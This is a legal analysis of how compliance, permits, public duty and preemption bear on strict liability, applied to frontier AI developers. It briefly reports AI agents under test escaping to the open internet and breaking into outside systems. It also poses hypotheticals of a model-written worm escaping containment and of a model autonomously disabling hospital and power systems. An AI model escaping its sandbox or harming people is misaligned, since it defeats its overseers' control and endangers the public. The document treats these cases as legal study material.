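# Regulatory Compliance, Government Authorisation and Public Duty as Defences to Strict Liability, and Their Use for Frontier AI

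## Strict liability and the forms of official approval

Strict liability is a rule of tort law, which lets an injured person seek compensation from whoever caused the injury. The ordinary rule, negligence, requires the injured person to prove that the defendant was careless, but strict liability does not. Common-law countries apply strict liability in only a few situations, including harm caused by wild animals and by activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous however carefully people conduct them.

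Governments tend to be involved in those same activities, for example by writing rules for explosives stores, licensing refineries and commissioning plutonium production. Defendants have long argued that such involvement should release them from liability, and courts and legislatures have given different answers depending on what the government did. The argument now matters to developers of the most powerful AI models because American legislators have begun to write safety rules for these models, and some proposals would protect developers who comply from lawsuits.

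### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence claim requires a duty to take reasonable care, a breach of that duty, causation, and harm of a kind the law compensates. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that this duty covers nearly every risky activity by default, including AI development. Official rules serve as evidence of whether the defendant took reasonable care. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive proof of carelessness, while compliance is usually necessary to escape liability but not sufficient.

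In one of their examples, researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. In negligence, the owners of those machines must show that the company's precautions fell short of what was reasonable, which means a long argument about containment engineering. Under strict liability, they need only prove that the company's activity caused the damage.

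The modern doctrine of strict liability starts with the House of Lords' judgment in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, who owned a mill, hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. Beneath the site lay five old vertical shafts, packed with soil and rubbish, and nobody seems to have known that they led to disused workings which Thomas Fletcher's coal mine had by then reached. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through the shafts and flooded the mine. The engineer and contractor had noticed the shafts but did not take reasonable care over them. The mill owners had taken no part in the work and knew of no defect, so a claim that they themselves had been careless was weak.

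Fletcher lost in the Court of Exchequer, won unanimously on appeal in the Exchequer Chamber, and won again in the House of Lords. In the Exchequer Chamber, Mr Justice Blackburn held that a person who "for his own purposes" stores on his land something that will probably cause damage if it gets out must contain it "at his peril". In the Lords, Lord Cairns agreed and tied the rule to a "non-natural use" of the land, while Lord Cranworth held the owner responsible "however careful he may have been". The judges had large-scale dangers in mind. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords noted that Rylands's reservoir held over four million gallons and that Cairns, while still a barrister, had advised on compensation after a reservoir disaster.

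Two details of Blackburn's wording mattered later. He said an owner could excuse himself by showing that the escape was the claimant's own fault, or perhaps an act of God, but left open what other excuses would suffice because none arose on the facts. He also described the owner as acting "for his own purposes", so anyone storing water, gas or explosives for somebody else's purposes, especially the public's, could argue that the rule did not apply to them.

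### The American test for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts reached a similar place by way of the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, sets out the common law as a set of numbered rules. A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it, but courts adopt these often. Section 519 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) makes a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity liable for the resulting harm even after the utmost care, and confines that liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous in the first place. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify:

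- a high degree of risk of some harm to people or property
- the likelihood that the harm will be great
- the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care
- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage
- how inappropriate the activity is to the place where it happens
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Judges weigh the six factors together, so an activity can qualify even if one of them points the other way. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* overstates the factors by calling them "six elements of proof", because a claimant has to establish every element of a claim.

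The *Restatement (Third)* cut the list to two conditions, both of which must hold. Under § 20, as reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching materials *Strict Liability*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is "not one of common usage". The text no longer mentions location or community value. Common usage was formerly one consideration among six, but it now prevents an activity from counting as abnormally dangerous.

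The same materials apply the test to two hypotheticals. In the first, a farmer burns off the straw on much of his fifty acres. Even with every reasonable precaution, such fires escape about one time in ten, and the damage to neighbours is then likely to be substantial. The first condition seems satisfied, so the case probably depends on how common such burning is. In the second, a factory in a residential district stores a toxic by-product in bins, with reasonable care and in line with the applicable regulations. The bins must sometimes stand open, and sooner or later the wind will quite likely carry fumes to the neighbours. Section 20 does not make the factory's compliance relevant as such, so the factory is strictly liable if the remaining risk is highly significant and the activity uncommon.

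### Has a court put frontier AI in this category?

No court appears to have done so as of December 2026. The claims that have reached judges so far rest on other theories. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, published by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

Many of these suits use the words "strict liability" in the sense of product liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for a defective product. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that in May 2025 a federal court in Florida let such claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* by treating a chatbot as a product. The consolidated ChatGPT litigation that the National Law Review describes and the Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI of 1 June 2026 also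 make product liability claims. Two of the complaint's ten counts allege strict liability, one for defective design and one for failure to warn, and neither alleges an abnormally dangerous activity. A claimant must prove a defect or a missing warning in a product case, but needs to prove neither where the activity itself is abnormally dangerous.

The other theory has had academic supporters for some time. Renee Henson, for example, defended it in the *Temple Law Review* in 2024 for catastrophic harms caused by AI models. Concrete examples came in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) uses the developers' own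 account of their technology to argue that some risk remains whatever care anyone takes, because the models grow steadily better at breaking into computer systems and the guardrails are imperfect. Porcaro expects somebody to try the argument in court before long, but concedes that it may fail, since the doctrine has traditionally dealt with injury and property damage and the July break-ins mostly exposed data. As late as 18 November 2026, Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation, was still describing what a strict liability system for AI would achieve if one existed.

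*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) makes the most careful case against expecting courts to treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. It defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers and finds it the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to them today. Two of the obstacles it identifies are doctrinal. First, courts have generally refused to apply the category to people who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. Gun makers, for example, have avoided strict liability on the ground that the danger lies in improper use and not in the sale. Second, the category excludes activities of common usage, and this exclusion will become a greater obstacle as more firms in more countries learn to build highly capable models.

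The first obstacle seems weaker where the developer is running the model itself, as OpenAI was in July, because there has been no sale. The second depends on how a court describes the activity. Using AI is already common, but only a few firms train and release the most capable systems. Van der Merwe and colleagues made this point in 2024 and thought on that basis that the activity "could conceivably qualify" as abnormally dangerous, though they warned that judges are reluctant to add to the list of such activities. A legislature could settle the matter by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, as one model bill proposes.

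### What the government did, and what follows in law

Phrases like "the government approved it" can refer to very different events. To distinguish them, suppose that a government department had been involved with Rylands's reservoir from the start.

The government might have set rules for the reservoir in Rylands v Fletcher, such as the thickness of its banks or the frequency of inspections, while leaving the owner to decide whether to build. It might have permitted this particular reservoir after looking at the plans, in which case an official has judged the project itself but the owner can still drop it. It might have ordered a water company to keep the reservoir full for the town, leaving the company no choice. Or it might have dug the reservoir and run it with its own staff. These categories overlap in practice. A licence usually comes with rules attached, and a firm that builds weapons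 to government drawings falls somewhere between obeying an order and acting as an arm of the government. Fletcher loses the same mine in every version, but the defendant's plea for release becomes more appealing as its freedom to refuse shrinks.

The legal consequences differ as much as the acts do, though lawyers in conversation call nearly all of them "defences".

In some cases the claim fails because the claimant cannot prove one of its elements. The Restatement's public-duty exception, for example, excludes activities done under a legal duty from strict liability. Under such a rule, Fletcher has no strict liability claim, but he can still sue for negligence.

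A defence in the proper sense applies only after Fletcher has proved his whole case. The owner then bears the burden of proving a further fact that defeats it, such as Fletcher's own fault. A legislature can make compliance with safety rules a complete or partial defence of this kind, or merely a presumption that Fletcher may rebut with other evidence.

Immunity depends on who the defendant is. A government that has not consented to be sued need not answer the claim, however strong the facts, and the case can end before anyone examines the shafts. The protection does not automatically extend to others, so the contractor who dug the reservoir may still have to defend the claim.

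Preemption is specific to federal systems. In the United States, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and most damages claims, including those for abnormally dangerous activities, arise under state law. If a federal statute displaces Fletcher's strict liability claim, he cannot bring it against anyone the statute covers. A broadly drafted provision may also displace a negligence claim. If no state claim survives, he recovers nothing unless federal law provides a substitute. Congress often adds a savings clause to preserve ordinary damages claims, and much of the litigation is then about how far the savings clause and the preemption provision limit each other.

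| Rule | What the government did | Effect on a damages claim |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance defence | Set safety rules | Defence, or a presumption the claimant can rebut |
| Safe harbour | Set conditions and promised protection for meeting them | Reduced liability or none, on the statute's terms |
| Statutory authority (English and Commonwealth law) | Authorised the activity by statute | Defence, if the harm was unavoidable |
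| Public-duty exception | Ordered the activity | Strict liability claim fails on its elements |
| Sovereign immunity | Carried on the activity itself | Immunity, except where the government has consented to suit |
| Government contractor defence | Specified what a private firm built or did | Displacement of state law, or a share in the government's immunity |
| Preemption | Legislated, or approved a product under a federal statute | State claim displaced |
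| Enumerated defences | Wrote a closed list of defences into a liability statute | Any defence outside the list fails |

### The test case

These rules can be compared by applying them to one hypothetical accident. A developer trains a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold for regulation in most American bills. A federal agency evaluates the model before release. The developer publishes and follows a safety framework, a document setting out how it will look for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Later the model, acting without human direction, disables hospital and power systems, killing 120 people and causing $1.5 billion in property damage. The victims' families sue. They do not prove carelessness, and the court treats the developer's activity as abnormally dangerous.

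Several of these facts remove disputes that would take up much of a real trial. The harm is physical, so Porcaro's worry about data theft does not arise. No hacker is involved, so the developer cannot argue that a criminal's misuse breaks the chain of responsibility. Ramakrishnan also notes that a 2025 California law bars defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

The test case assumes that the families cannot prove carelessness and must rely on strict liability. This is a larger assumption than it looks, because Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from the bare fact that a model malfunctioned badly, and under his proposal the families could well win without strict liability. The court's classification of the activity is the most generous assumption, given how judges have treated sellers of dangerous things.

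On these facts, the developer would owe the full amount if no officials had been involved. The agency examined the model, but unless a statute forbids release without its consent, that examination did not amount to permission, and it was certainly not an order. The framework is also an unusual kind of rule. California and New York now require frontier developers to have one, but the developer writes much of its content, so a developer that follows its framework is partly keeping its own commitments.

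Other rules apply if the facts change slightly. If the agency must license every model before release, the developer can point to a permission. If Congress requires the developer to keep the model running for the hospitals that depend on it, the developer has a legal duty. If the Defense Department trains and operates the model itself, the families must sue the United States, and they can do so only to the extent that it has agreed to be sued.

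## Why following safety rules is no defence to strict liability

A defendant sued over an accident often begins by showing that it obeyed the safety rules. How much this helps depends on what the injured person has to prove.

### Compliance in negligence and product liability

In a negligence case, obeying an official rule is evidence of reasonable care, but American courts have long declined to treat it as conclusive. The US Supreme Court took this view in the late nineteenth century in *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*, the *Restatement (Second)* adopted it in § 288C, and § 16 of the *Restatement (Third)* keeps it. Courts usually reason that official standards set a minimum, so a jury may accept that a railway obeyed every statute and still find that a careful railway would have done more.

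Breaking a safety rule has a much larger effect than following one. Under § 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), a person who violates a safety statute without excuse is negligent, provided that the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. In *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, Geistfeld (2014) groups it with the compliance defence and preemption as the doctrines that govern how statutes affect tort claims, and reports that many scholars consider all three a muddle. Treating breach and compliance differently does make sense if the rules are minimum standards, because falling below a minimum is careless, while meeting it proves only that the defendant did what the law requires of everyone.

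Product liability, though also called strict, lies between negligence and liability for abnormally dangerous activities. In a dispute over design, proving a defect usually means arguing about whether a reasonable alternative existed. Under section 4(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, compliance with a safety regulation is relevant to whether a design is defective, but not conclusive. Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* describes this as the traditional rule, but notes that in late 2023 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court joined a small minority of states by declaring compliance evidence broadly inadmissible in product cases. Montana's highest court had already rejected § 4(b) in *Malcolm v. Evenflo Co., Inc*, a case about a child's car seat, because evidence of compliance would bring reasonableness and care into a claim that is supposed to exclude them. By contrast, a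 Texas statute presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met mandatory federal safety standards.

### Why evidence of care does not answer the claim

Compliance with safety rules helps a defendant much less when the activity is abnormally dangerous. The *Restatement (Second)* makes a person who carries on such an activity liable even if they exercised the utmost care. Compliance is evidence of care, and in most states it is not conclusive evidence of even reasonable care. It therefore cannot defeat a claim that would survive proof of perfect care.

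*Langan v. Valicopters, Inc* (1977), a Washington Supreme Court case about aerial spraying, shows that a regulatory standard may have little to do with the loss. The Langans grew organic vegetables in the Yakima Valley. In June 1973 a helicopter was spraying the farm next door, and some of the pesticide landed on their crops. A laboratory found 1.4 parts per million in the plants, below the federal limit of 2.0 for tomatoes and beans. But the Langans' organic growers' association had much stricter rules and withdrew its certification from the whole farm. The Langans pulled up the tomatoes and beans, sued, and won $5,500.

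Nobody seems to have argued that the federal limit excused the spraying. The argument would have been weak anyway, because the limit protects people who eat tomatoes, while the Langans' loss was that they could no longer sell theirs as organic. The court found that all six Restatement factors favoured strict liability. It relied on research showing that droplet size, turbulence from the aircraft and the weather make drift uncontrollable, so a careful pilot using a lawful chemical may still contaminate a neighbour's field. The defendants could also point to state statutes that oblige farmers to control pests. The court accepted this duty but did not see why performing it should destroy an organic farmer's crop without compensation.

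Holding crop sprayers strictly liable was a minority position at the time. Most courts that had held them liable had done so for negligence, and the judges could name only three other jurisdictions that applied strict liability.

### What a permit implies about who pays

A defendant with a permit has a better argument than one who has merely followed the rules. The permit may show that the government weighed the activity and decided that it should go ahead, and perhaps that the neighbours should put up with the consequences. Defence lawyers and several farming and forestry associations made roughly this argument to the Oregon Supreme Court in *Koos v. Roth* (1982).

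Kenneth Roth grew grass seed on 55 leased acres. After the harvest he ploughed a protective strip around the field, brought in a crew with mobile water tanks and burned off the straw. A whirlwind probably carried burning material next door, where the fire did $8,017 of damage to George and Agnes Koos's property. Roth's precautions went beyond what was customary, and the trial judge found no evidence of negligence. The case closely resembles the straw-burning hypothetical in the previous section, including in how often such fires escape, which the local fire chief put at about one in eight and did not blame on carelessness.

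Roth had the required permit, and his supporters cited a legislative declaration that restricting field burning before farmers had a feasible alternative could seriously harm the public welfare. Justice Hans Linde found that the declaration was part of a pollution statute and concerned smoke, not the danger of fire, so it did not relieve anyone of the costs of harm to others. He also pointed out that Oregon licensed the handling of explosives, dangerous gas and pesticides, and its courts had already imposed strict liability for all three. A rule that a permit excuses its holder would have undone those decisions.

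In *McLane v. Northwest Natural Gas* (1970), the Oregon Supreme Court applied strict liability to a fatal explosion of stored gas. It held that authorising a dangerous activity does not show an intention to decide in advance who should bear the loss when the activity causes harm without negligence. Compliance with safety regulations would not prevent strict liability either, even if those regulations fixed the standard of care for negligence. The court also quoted a draft Restatement comment under which a legislature that grants permission normally means that the defendant may proceed but must pay for any harm, unless special circumstances show a different intention. The rule about permits is therefore a presumption about what legislatures mean, and a legislature can protect permit holders by saying so clearly.

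Oregon's fire statutes gave no such sign, and one stated that permission to start a fire did not relieve the holder of legal liability for property damage. A supporter of Roth argued that liability must depend on unsafe burning, because another clause treated an escaped fire as initial evidence that the burning "was not safe". Linde thought that clause concerned penalties for breaking the statute, since a legislature with civil liability in mind would probably have used a word like "negligent".

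The court's reading of the statutes rested on an argument about the purpose of a damages claim. The court had to decide "who shall pay for harm that has been done", not whether field burning should continue, and the loss was a cost of the activity whoever bore it. Growers said that their industry was valuable but could not survive the extra cost of insurance against strict liability. Linde thought this was no more logical than saying that an activity becomes more valuable when other people bear its costs. If the state wanted to support the grass seed industry, it had better ways to do so than leaving neighbouring farmers to bear the losses.

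Not every state would go as far as Linde, who declined to weigh the activity's value to the community, the sixth factor in the *Restatement (Second)*. The *Restatement (Third)* explicitly rejects that factor, according to Simons's *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*. In a state that still applies all six factors, a legislature's praise for an industry might help the defendant, but only in arguing that the activity is not abnormally dangerous to begin with.

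### Safety rules as evidence of danger

In *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp* (1991), the Washington Supreme Court treated the regulations as evidence against the company that relied on them. Pyrodyne ran a public fireworks display on 4 July 1987. One of its mortars tipped over and fired a shell 500 feet horizontally, where it exploded near the crowd. The explosion set Danny Klein's clothes on fire, burned his face and seriously injured his eyes. It also destroyed the evidence of what had gone wrong.

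Washington required people who fire such displays to pass a written examination and to have assisted at six or more public displays, and state officials had to investigate every applicant. Pyrodyne argued that compliance with these rules would eliminate the high risk. The majority thought it would only reduce the risk, and treated the need for such elaborate rules as proof that fireworks were dangerous. They found support in a statute that required at least $1 million of insurance or a bond for each display, which suggested that legislators expected serious accidents even when operators followed the rules. The Kleins disputed that Pyrodyne had complied, alleging among other things that its staff had not buried the mortar tubes properly and had let the crowd stand too close. The majority did not need to resolve this, since on their view full compliance would not have changed Pyrodyne's liability.

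In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), which appears in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, an expert testified that blasting vibrations within federal guidelines could still damage a house standing on loose fill. Maine's highest court cited that testimony when it abandoned its rule that blasting victims must prove negligence. It also rejected the company's argument that performance standards for quarries showed that the legislature had already dealt with liability for blasting.

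Justice Linde wrote in *Koos* that if a permit requirement alone proved exceptional danger, strict liability would become the rule in wide areas of modern life, so a court has to look at the particular scheme. Oregon's fire officials granted permission for individual burns based on the day's conditions and could require precautions against the fire spreading. Linde took this as recognition of an exceptional danger.

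### Safety rules as evidence that care is enough

Three of the nine judges in *Klein* drew the opposite conclusion from the fireworks rules. Justice James Dolliver, who had written the *Langan* opinion, agreed that Pyrodyne was liable, but only because he read the insurance statute as imposing liability. In his view, the legislature had judged that the care it required would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and the court should not second-guess that judgment. On this approach, compliance helps to persuade the court that an activity is not abnormally dangerous, but it still does not excuse anyone who carries on an activity that is.

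Precedent supported Dolliver. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power* (1984), the same court had held that piping natural gas underground was not abnormally dangerous, partly because the law required corrosion control, pipe testing, leak investigation and an added smell so that people would notice escaping gas. In 1998, an Illinois appeal court declined to follow *Klein* in a fireworks case, observing that the state legislature had regulated fireworks without calling them ultrahazardous. In *Edwards v. Post Transportation* (1991), a driver pumped sulphuric acid into the wrong tank at a waste treatment plant and released toxic gas. The California court reasoned that special training and other rules for people who transport the acid eliminated the special risk of handling it.

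Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999) examined roughly 100 decisions and concluded that strict liability for such activities had nearly disappeared. It found that courts quote the Restatement's statement that no single factor is decisive, then reject the claim because reasonable care could have controlled the risk. Most courts that expressly considered safety regulations took them as further support for this conclusion, but there were few such courts. Boston counted about half a dozen decisions that relied on regulation in this way, and cited contrary cases from New Jersey and Utah.

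"Extinction" also seems too strong a word for the older categories. The Maine court in *Dyer* counted at least 41 states with some form of strict liability for blasting. Boston's evidence is more persuasive for newer activities, where scholars had predicted that strict liability would expand and it did not. Frontier AI development would be a very new activity.

The best-known refusal to extend the category of activities subject to strict liability is the Seventh Circuit's *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990). A tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, in a railway yard in the Chicago suburbs, and about 3,000 people had to leave the area temporarily. In 1987 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had held the company that shipped the chemical strictly liable. The appeal court reversed, holding that reasonable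 care could prevent such spills. It also held that the relevant activity was transporting the chemical by rail, so the chemical's dangerous properties were not enough to make the shipper strictly liable. Simons notes that the *Restatement (Third)*'s drafters criticised the opinion, by Judge Richard Posner, for leaving out every ethical argument for strict liability. The argument that negligence law gives a company enough incentive to be careful does not address the view that it should pay for unusual risks it imposes on others.

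The courts also disagree about how much risk the rules have to remove. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second)* refers to an inability to "eliminate" the risk by reasonable care, and the *Klein* majority applied that word strictly to Pyrodyne. The *New Meadows* judges asked only whether care could reduce the risk until it was no longer high, and Boston found that most courts did the same. The *Restatement (Third)* is closer to *New Meadows*, because its test is whether a highly significant risk remains when everyone takes reasonable care. A defendant can therefore still argue under it that following the rules reduces the risk enough.

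### Punitive damages

Compliance can also affect punitive damages, which courts award to punish bad conduct rather than to compensate the victim. They usually depend on the defendant's state of mind, so evidence of care is relevant to them even where it was irrelevant to liability. In *Malcolm*, the Montana court held that evidence of compliance with the federal car-seat standard was generally inadmissible on liability, but it reversed the punitive award because the manufacturer's efforts to comply bore on whether it had acted with malice. One judge would also have reversed the compensatory award, because the trial judge had let the child's family, but not the manufacturer, use the federal test results.

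Breaking a safety rule, however, can count against the defendant. Patrick Langan testified that a helicopter had sprayed while flying low over his house, which a state rule prohibited without permission, and the Washington judges held that this justified letting the jury consider wanton misconduct. Federal regulation may raise a separate question about punitive damages. In the plutonium case *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether federal nuclear law ruled them out.

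### The test case

In the test case, the developer's compliance with its safety framework and the agency's evaluation would help it against a negligence claim and probably against a claim for punitive damages. They would not defeat the strict liability claim, so the developer would still owe the full amount. A licence would not change this unless the licensing statute showed that Congress meant to relieve the developer of that cost. Under the reasoning in *Koos*, a statute that did not mention damages would not be enough.

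The developer would do better to use the same rules to contest whether its activity is abnormally dangerous, which the judge decides. It could cite *New Meadows* and argue that evaluations and safety frameworks keep the risk within acceptable limits. The families could cite *Klein* in reply and argue that legislators singled out the most powerful models because they considered them unusually dangerous.

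Current rules for frontier AI seem to be weak evidence for both sides. The gas regulations in *New Meadows* required measures whose effects engineers understood. A safety framework is largely the developer's own work, so it is hard to infer from it that the risk is under control. But a duty to publish a framework is much less stringent than Oregon's permits for individual fires, so it is weaker evidence that lawmakers saw an exceptional danger. A licensing system with demanding technical tests would give both sides a better argument.

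If the developer won on classification by persuading the court that following the rules makes its models safe, it would then have to explain how 120 people died. The California judges in *Edwards* reasoned that if an activity is dangerous only when somebody is careless, any damage must have resulted from negligence. The families would ask the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself, as Ramakrishnan proposes. If the jury refused, perhaps because the developer had followed its framework so carefully, the families would recover nothing. Courts that reject strict liability because reasonable care is enough tend to assume that negligence law will compensate the victims, which would not happen in the test case.

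## Nuclear accidents and the federal safety standard

American states may not set their own radiation safety rules unless the federal regulator agrees to share its authority. A nuclear company that has followed the federal rules can therefore argue that Congress gave a federal agency authority over the whole subject, so a jury applying state law may not demand more than the agency did. This is a better argument than a farmer with a burning permit has. Courts have accepted it in some cases and rejected it in others.

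### Plutonium in Karen Silkwood's apartment

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant near Crescent, Oklahoma, that made plutonium fuel pins for reactors. In the autumn of 1974 she was collecting evidence of safety violations at the plant for her union. On 5 November, after several hours of grinding and polishing plutonium samples, she found contamination on her hand, arm, neck and hair. Staff cleaned it off and gave her kits to collect urine samples at home. She tested positive again the next day. On 7 November her readings were high, and a company team found plutonium in her apartment, including on a package of bologna and cheese in the refrigerator. Six days later she died in an unrelated car accident on her way to meet a *New York Times* reporter.

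Nobody established how the plutonium got into Karen Silkwood's apartment. Both sides agreed that somebody had added plutonium to her urine samples, but no evidence showed who. When her father sued, Kerr-McGee admitted that the plutonium in the apartment came from its plant but argued that she had taken it home deliberately to embarrass the company. Chief Judge Theis told the jurors that Kerr-McGee was strictly liable if it failed to prove this, and that they did not need to decide how the plutonium had escaped. He also asked them whether the company had been negligent, in case an appeal court disagreed with him about strict liability.

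Kerr-McGee also argued that it had substantially complied with the federal rules, but the evidence was mixed. Investigators from the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found only one violation in the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. But about 0.52% of the plutonium that the plant had received over several years was missing, slightly more than the permitted 0.5%. An official also testified that the company was not keeping radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", which the rules required in addition to the numerical limits.

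The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1979), explained why even perfect compliance would not have been enough. Under the rules, half a gram of plutonium could leave the building without setting off a detector, so a worker who went out twice a day could remove a pound in about nineteen months. The loss could go unnoticed because the inventory rules allowed nine or ten pounds to be unaccounted for. A Kerr-McGee witness described a pound of plutonium loose among the public as "sheer havoc and death".

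Theis also thought it unwise to treat the rules for a young industry as conclusive on safety. The commission had written many of them before the problems they dealt with had fully appeared, for plants that differed greatly, and had expected companies to add their own precautions. He was unwilling to treat the exposure limits as conclusive either, because they balanced social benefit against a risk that scientists could not yet measure, and the regulator did not claim that exposure below them was harmless.

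The judge gave compliance more weight on punitive damages. He told the jury that full compliance was strong and "probably conclusive" evidence against punishing the company, unless the rules were scientifically unsound, the company had in fact broken them, the agency had not enforced them, or the company knew or should have known that a rule would not achieve its purpose. Kerr-McGee claimed only substantial compliance, so it was entitled to somewhat less credit.

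The jury found that Silkwood had not deliberately taken the plutonium and that the company had been negligent. It awarded $500,000 for her injuries, $5,000 for her belongings and $10 million in punitive damages.

### Why exclusive federal regulation did not displace the award

On appeal, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corporation* (1981), the Tenth Circuit upheld only the $5,000 strict liability award for her belongings. It held that workers' compensation was the only remedy for her injuries because the contamination was connected with her job. It struck out the punitive damages because a state that punishes a company for its handling of radiation is in effect regulating radiation. The court rejected the substantial compliance argument against the $5,000 award because it thought that paying for property damaged by escaped plutonium would not seriously interfere with federal regulation. It added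 that strict liability might interfere in other cases, where it conflicted with federal limits on what a plant may release.

Neither side appealed the decisions on Silkwood's belongings or her injuries, so the only issue before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984) was the $10 million award. The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal law did not displace it. Kerr-McGee had argued that the award was barred because the Court had held less than a year earlier that the federal government occupies the entire field of nuclear safety.

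Justice Byron White looked instead at what remedies Congress had expected people injured by radiation to have. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the industry to private companies but gave victims no federal claim, and White found it hard to believe that Congress had silently taken away their state claims as well. When Congress later discussed compensation for nuclear accidents, it assumed that state tort law would apply, including strict liability where a state had adopted it. White admitted that damages put pressure on companies to meet state standards, which fit poorly with exclusive federal regulation, but he concluded that Congress had chosen "to tolerate whatever tension there was". Federal law would override state damages only if they irreconcilably conflicted with a federal standard or frustrated the purposes of federal law.

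Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had excluded the states largely because they lacked technical expertise. He saw little sense in letting a jury, which had even less expertise, impose heavy penalties for breaking safety standards it had set itself. This is a good argument about how Congress should have designed the system, but White had better evidence of what Congress had assumed. The Court sent the case back, and Kerr-McGee remained free to argue that $10 million was too much.

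### Insurance, a cap and waived defences

Much of White's evidence came from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress passed it because companies considering nuclear power worried that one accident could bankrupt them. The regulator could require the operator of a licensed facility to obtain up to $60 million in private financial protection, and the government would cover the next $500 million. The Act capped total liability for a single accident at the resulting $560 million, so victims could go partly uncompensated if their combined losses were larger. The Act did not cover Silkwood's case, because the regulator did not require plutonium processing plants to carry this protection until 1977.

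Price-Anderson left state law to decide whether an operator was liable. By 1966 members of Congress were concerned that some states might not apply strict liability. They considered and rejected a federal claim, and instead let the regulator require operators to waive certain defences in advance for any "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a substantial release beyond the site that caused, or probably would cause, substantial damage there. After such an accident the operator could not contest fault, rely on a time limit shorter than ten years, or claim charitable or governmental immunity. A city-owned power company, for example, could not use the immunity that its state gave to public bodies. An operator also could not defend itself by proving that it had followed every rule, because fault was no longer in dispute.

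Congress therefore limited the nuclear industry's total liability but removed defences in the worst accidents. This waiver of defences did not extend to punitive damages.

The accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979 did not qualify as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, and lawsuits about it spread through state and federal courts. In 1988 Congress responded by making every claim for a nuclear accident a federal "public liability action". It also barred punitive damages against anyone the government had agreed to indemnify, which reversed much of the practical effect of *Silkwood*. Congress told judges to derive the liability rules from the law of the state where the accident happened, unless that law was "inconsistent with the provisions of" the section containing Price-Anderson's insurance and liability scheme.

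### Federal dose limits as the whole duty

Federal regulations limit the radiation dose that workers and the public may receive from a licensed facility. After 1988, defendants argued that these limits were the only standard of care, and several federal appeals courts agreed. In *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison* (1994), the Seventh Circuit held that federal regulations must be "the sole measure of the defendants' duty". The Third Circuit reached the same conclusion in the Three Mile Island litigation, *In re TMI* (1995), as did the Eleventh Circuit in 1998.

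Under this approach, state law still supplies the other elements of the claim, such as causation and damage, but federal law sets the duty. A person whose dose was below the limit loses, even with good evidence that the radiation caused their cancer. This works like a regulatory compliance defence but is harder on the claimant, who has to prove a breach of the limit. It also leaves strict liability with almost no role, as Theis had said when Kerr-McGee made a similar argument in 1979.

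Lawyers disagree about how many appeals courts have accepted the rule. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Eighth Circuit Creates Circuit Split Under Price-Anderson Act* (2024) counts five. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) counts three, leaving out the Sixth Circuit because it dealt only with a time limit, and the Ninth because it discussed the point in the Hanford litigation without needing to decide it. The lower count is more accurate because it includes only courts that had to answer the question.

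### The St. Louis case

The sisters Nikki Steiner Mazzocchio and Angela Steiner Kraus lived for many years in apartments near St. Louis that were flooded by Coldwater Creek. In 2018 doctors diagnosed both with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They blame radioactive waste left over from uranium processing for the federal government during the Second World War. According to their complaint, the Cotter Corporation bought waste stored beside the creek in the late 1960s, shipped some of it to Colorado and mixed the rest with soil that went to a landfill. Cotter certified that the site was clean, but later surveys found that it was not. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

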